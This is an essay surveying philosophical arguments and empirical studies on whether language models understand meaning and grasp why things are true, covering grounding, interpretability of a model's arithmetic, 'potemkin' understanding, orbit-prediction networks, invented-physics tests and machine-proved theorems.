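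The examples are good evidence that intentions settle ambiguities. They are less convincing about a sentence such as "7 is a prime number", where it isn't obvious what an intention would settle. The second premise also depends on what an intention is. After writing "bat", a model goes on to mention wings if the story is about caves but not if it is about cricket. On Dennett's view, if attributing an intention to the model helps us predict this, there may be nothing more to having one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think having an intention takes more than that, and point out that text alone gives a model no information about the things its words are supposed to refer to.

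Other philosophers deny that a speaker needs such information. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and later Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, defended versions of *externalism*, the view that what words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. According to Rhee's summary of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a model learns from words with a history of use, not from bare strings of letters. Someone who has merely heard the name "Peano" can ask who Peano was, and her question is about the Italian mathematician because of how other people have used his name. If this connection to other people's use is enough for her to refer to him, it might be enough for a model.

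But something has to make a speaker part of the chain. A parrot that picks up the word "Peano" at a lecture doesn't refer to him when it repeats the word. Saul Kripke, who made this account of names famous, required each new speaker to *intend* to use the name for the same person as before. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models lack such intentions. They accept that people sometimes borrow a meaning they don't know. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it, unsure which kind of bat it was, her report means whatever the original speaker meant. They think this is rare, though, and a model that composes a new sentence about a bat isn't repeating anyone.

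Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. Their conclusion is therefore consistent with the model performing competently and concerns only whether its words mean anything.

### The vector grounding problem

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reformulated Harnad's question for machines that compute with vectors. They asked how a vector, or the text it helps to produce, could be about anything outside the model. According to Rhee, they separate five things that people call grounding:

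- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with what it refers to.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with perception and movement.
- *Relational* grounding connects words with other words.
- *Communicative* grounding is the work two people do in a conversation to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects words with stored knowledge.

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to things in the world without cameras or limbs, but that relations among words are not enough. They require an internal state to carry information about something in the world, which is Dretske's idea, and to have a history of selection that gives it the function of doing so, which is Millikan's.

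A model's internal states could plausibly carry such information, since Parisians affect what people write about Paris, and that writing affects the model's weights. It is harder to say what function training gives the states. Training on existing text keeps whatever helps the model predict words, so a state might have the function of tracking Paris or only that of tracking sentences about Paris. The same difficulty arises with Millikan's frog, whose states might have the function of tracking flies or only small dark things. Later training that rewards true answers and penalises false ones gives a better reason to think that the function is to track Paris itself. This is one reason it matters whether that training changes more than the model's surface behaviour.

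Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable writings and interpret them, or can put the question to a model and interpret what it produces. For a situation *h*, which includes the question and what the person already knows, they call the sets of propositions that result P_human(*h*) and P_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

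P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that the model's answer contains nothing that an ideally careful reader couldn't have got from the writings. Otherwise the model has hallucinated.

Suppose that, according to the reliable sources, a tower is in Paris and opened in 1889. "It is in Paris" is a sound but incomplete answer, and "it opened in 1890" is a hallucination. If the sources wrongly gave 1890, an answer repeating that date would be false but not a hallucination. A guess that nothing in the sources supported would be a hallucination even if it were true.

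On this account, people can also learn about the world by experience, but language models can't. They rely on text by people who have already connected the words with things. Floridi and colleagues infer that a model's apparent command of meaning derives from human experience, and advise against attributing any understanding to the model. Their analysis supports the inference better than the advice, because they deliberately leave out how brains and models work inside, and so can't show that nothing inside a model amounts to understanding. People also rely on other people's experience for most of what they know about electrons and ancient Rome, though they have some experience of their own to build on.

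Rhee takes a position between these. He thinks it is a mistake to picture reference as a link between one word and one thing. Nobody can inspect the images in another person's head, so we judge what others are referring to by how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to a topic. He calls the pattern of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and uses that go with a word its *referential profile*. A language model has no memories of Paris, but it can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas and keep to the right one throughout a conversation. In Rhee's view, training turns the traces of human practice in language into stable relations among numbers, which may give the model a "derivative" kind of reference without human understanding.

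"Derivative" here refers to where the ability came from, unlike "derived" when it describes a printed word's intentionality. The model learned to distinguish the two cities from people's writing, but after training, this ability doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Whether the ability amounts to being about the cities is still disputed. If it does, learning it from people is no more of an objection for the model than it would be for a child.

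Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks it is a mistake to look inside the model, because he locates meaning and correctness in human practice. People decide whether an output is right and whether it counts as a reason or as evidence, and they bear the responsibility if they rely on it. A model can't undertake a commitment or lose its entitlement to one. Greater capability wouldn't change this, because he is describing a position in a community and not an ability. His claim is therefore hard to refute by experiment, but it is a claim about accountability. Someone alone on a desert island could grasp why a theorem is true with nobody to hold her to it, so understanding may not require accountability.

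### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, worked out how the stand-in's parts influenced one another, and tested the results by interfering with the original model.

They found two parallel processes. One estimated the sum's rough size, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

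The model's explanation of addition is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model got its answer. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by getting better at predicting sums. People can't report how their brains work out where a cricket ball will land either. A good explanation from a language model is therefore weak evidence about the process behind its answer. It can show that the model can give the reasons a method works, which is part of grasping why it works, but not that the model used those reasons to reach the answer.

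The finding also bears on the quus problem. An engineer could check every case a column-by-column adding machine has to handle, but could not do the same for a process that estimates the size of a sum. There is therefore less reason to say that this part of the model computes addition rather than some function that agrees with it for small numbers. There is more reason to say the model computes addition when it writes out a long sum column by column, because the text then carries each intermediate result to the next step.

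If a model's account of its own arithmetic is unreliable, its account of any experiences it has deserves even more caution. Fenoglio describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and looked for an effect on the model's reports about its own state. The models sometimes reported the change correctly, but very unreliably. Their reports therefore have at least some connection to what happens inside them. This is still little evidence about whether models consciously experience comprehending, since a thermostat with a display can also report its own state.

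### Right definitions and wrong examples

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same assumption holds for language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from the villages of Russian legend that were only fronts with nothing behind them.

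In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about its choice, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept:

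| Task | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

On the first task, a rate of 1 means no better than a coin toss, so 0.55 means the models were wrong just over a quarter of the time. On the other tasks, 0.40 means two answers in five were wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example and then, in a separate conversation, to judge it. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its example in about a third of cases. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, this happened in less than 2 per cent of cases. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to questions it had written, about a third of its grades were wrong by the researchers' standard.

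The study shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept, let alone that they grasped why something counts as an example. It is less clear that the models' failures differ from human ones as much as the researchers claim. They did not report testing people on the same tasks, and many pupils can recite a definition without being able to apply it. The researchers partly answered this by making the keystones harder, so that a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Models that did so performed only modestly better on further examples.

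These models are now old. More recently, *KLEAR* (2026) tested models on three versions of Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3 per cent of all failures on the easiest version to 76.9 per cent on the hardest. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge to all eight models in the study, including Aya Expanse 32B, the models still answered only 62.7 to 94.3 per cent of the hardest questions correctly. All eight improved when the researchers also explained how to apply the knowledge. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context but overlooked gaps in faulty definitions and rejected some correct ones.

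### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

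They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of positions. It learned nothing but orbits, so it wasn't a language model, though it learned in the same way, by predicting the next token. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then trained it briefly to give the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

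*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Its forces were badly wrong. The researchers used another program to search for a formula that fitted them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple comparison model that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

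Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. Some of the networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so they had learned as much about the board as their task required.

The orbit network performs almost perfectly without grasping why the planets move as they do. This confirms for learned programs what SymPy showed for hand-written ones. Networks may still be able to learn such laws, though. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the original network received its input, with each coordinate given as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for "cat" and "seven", and the network never learned a precise map of space.

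Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, a network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an *R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999). Physics suggests why. If a planet has just moved from **r**₁ to **r**₂, its next position is approximately

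**r**₃ = 2**r**₂ − **r**₁ + **a** × (Δ*t*)²,

where **a** is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, and Δ*t* is the time between positions. Without any force, an object that has moved from 1 to 3 along a line will reach 5. If it reaches only 4.8, something has pulled it back. A network that has to predict **r**₃ from two positions therefore has little choice but to work out the pull.

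The networks with longer memories made more accurate long-range predictions, so training did not favour Newton's approach over Kepler's. The researchers had to block the easier method first, and they had to know what to look for, because the network encoded the force but never stated a law. The result shows that a network can contain the quantity that explains a pattern, which is necessary but not sufficient for grasping why the pattern holds.

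Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three actual language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other 440 times were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so this looks like another failure to apply knowledge, although the test covered only five solar systems.

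Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested the newer models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics they could not simply recall. In one imaginary world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object moves only while something pushes it, and a constant push for twice as long carries it twice as far. In our world, without friction, an object starting from rest would go four times as far. Another test used Aristotle's physics, and a third used a more complicated invented world. The models had to work out the rules from everyday descriptions of what happens, state them precisely, predict new cases and then look for errors in their own work.

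Across the three models, six of 15 attempts passed in the first world, six of 15 in the world with Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the third. In the third world, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often gave the wrong amount, because they slipped back into ordinary physics. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model's review reported none. The samples are small, and Zhang found that the language models he used as judges were not equally reliable in every world. Even so, the results suggest that the models partly grasp why things happen in a new setting.

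### New theorems

In mathematics, such mistakes tend to get caught. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the answer is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself, so that it eventually stays below *n* to the power of 1.01, for example. Zhang notes that in May 2026 OpenAI reported a counterexample constructed by one of its internal models, and that nine outside mathematicians helped verify it.

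In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many with machine-checked proofs. When a proof assistant such as Lean has accepted a proof, readers don't have to trust the model's prose, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. For example, Euclid's theorem states that "for every number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*." Without the last three words, the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it too. Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts that lack machine-checked proofs to verify them, and the release is too recent for them to have finished.

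The results are strong evidence of competent performance, because the models couldn't have looked up answers that nobody had. They are also some evidence that the models grasp why the theorems are true, since a proof gives reasons and finding a new one usually means adapting old ideas to a problem they didn't quite fit. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the models found the proofs. A system that produces thousands of failed attempts for every success, and relies on a checker to tell them apart, gives weaker evidence of insight than one that can usually identify its own successes. Some proofs also establish that a theorem is true by working through a long list of cases, without making it much clearer why it is true.

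When it comes to knowing what words refer to, language models are at the least disadvantage in mathematics, because mathematicians have never seen an infinite set either. If what matters about a number is its place among the other numbers, as Benacerraf thought, a system that can prove new theorems about numbers has a good claim to know what its number words refer to. Fenoglio would reply that people still decide what counts as correct. People who use a proof assistant leave much of that decision to a machine, but people built the machine and chose to accept its results.

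No finite number of theorems proved by models can refute Penrose, because his argument concerns everything mathematicians could ever come to know, and he could add that the models learned from human proofs. But his view predicts that computers will reach a limit, and the new results make it harder to say where that limit is. The results don't show whether a model experiences anything when it completes a proof, because Lean accepts the same proof whether or not its author was conscious.
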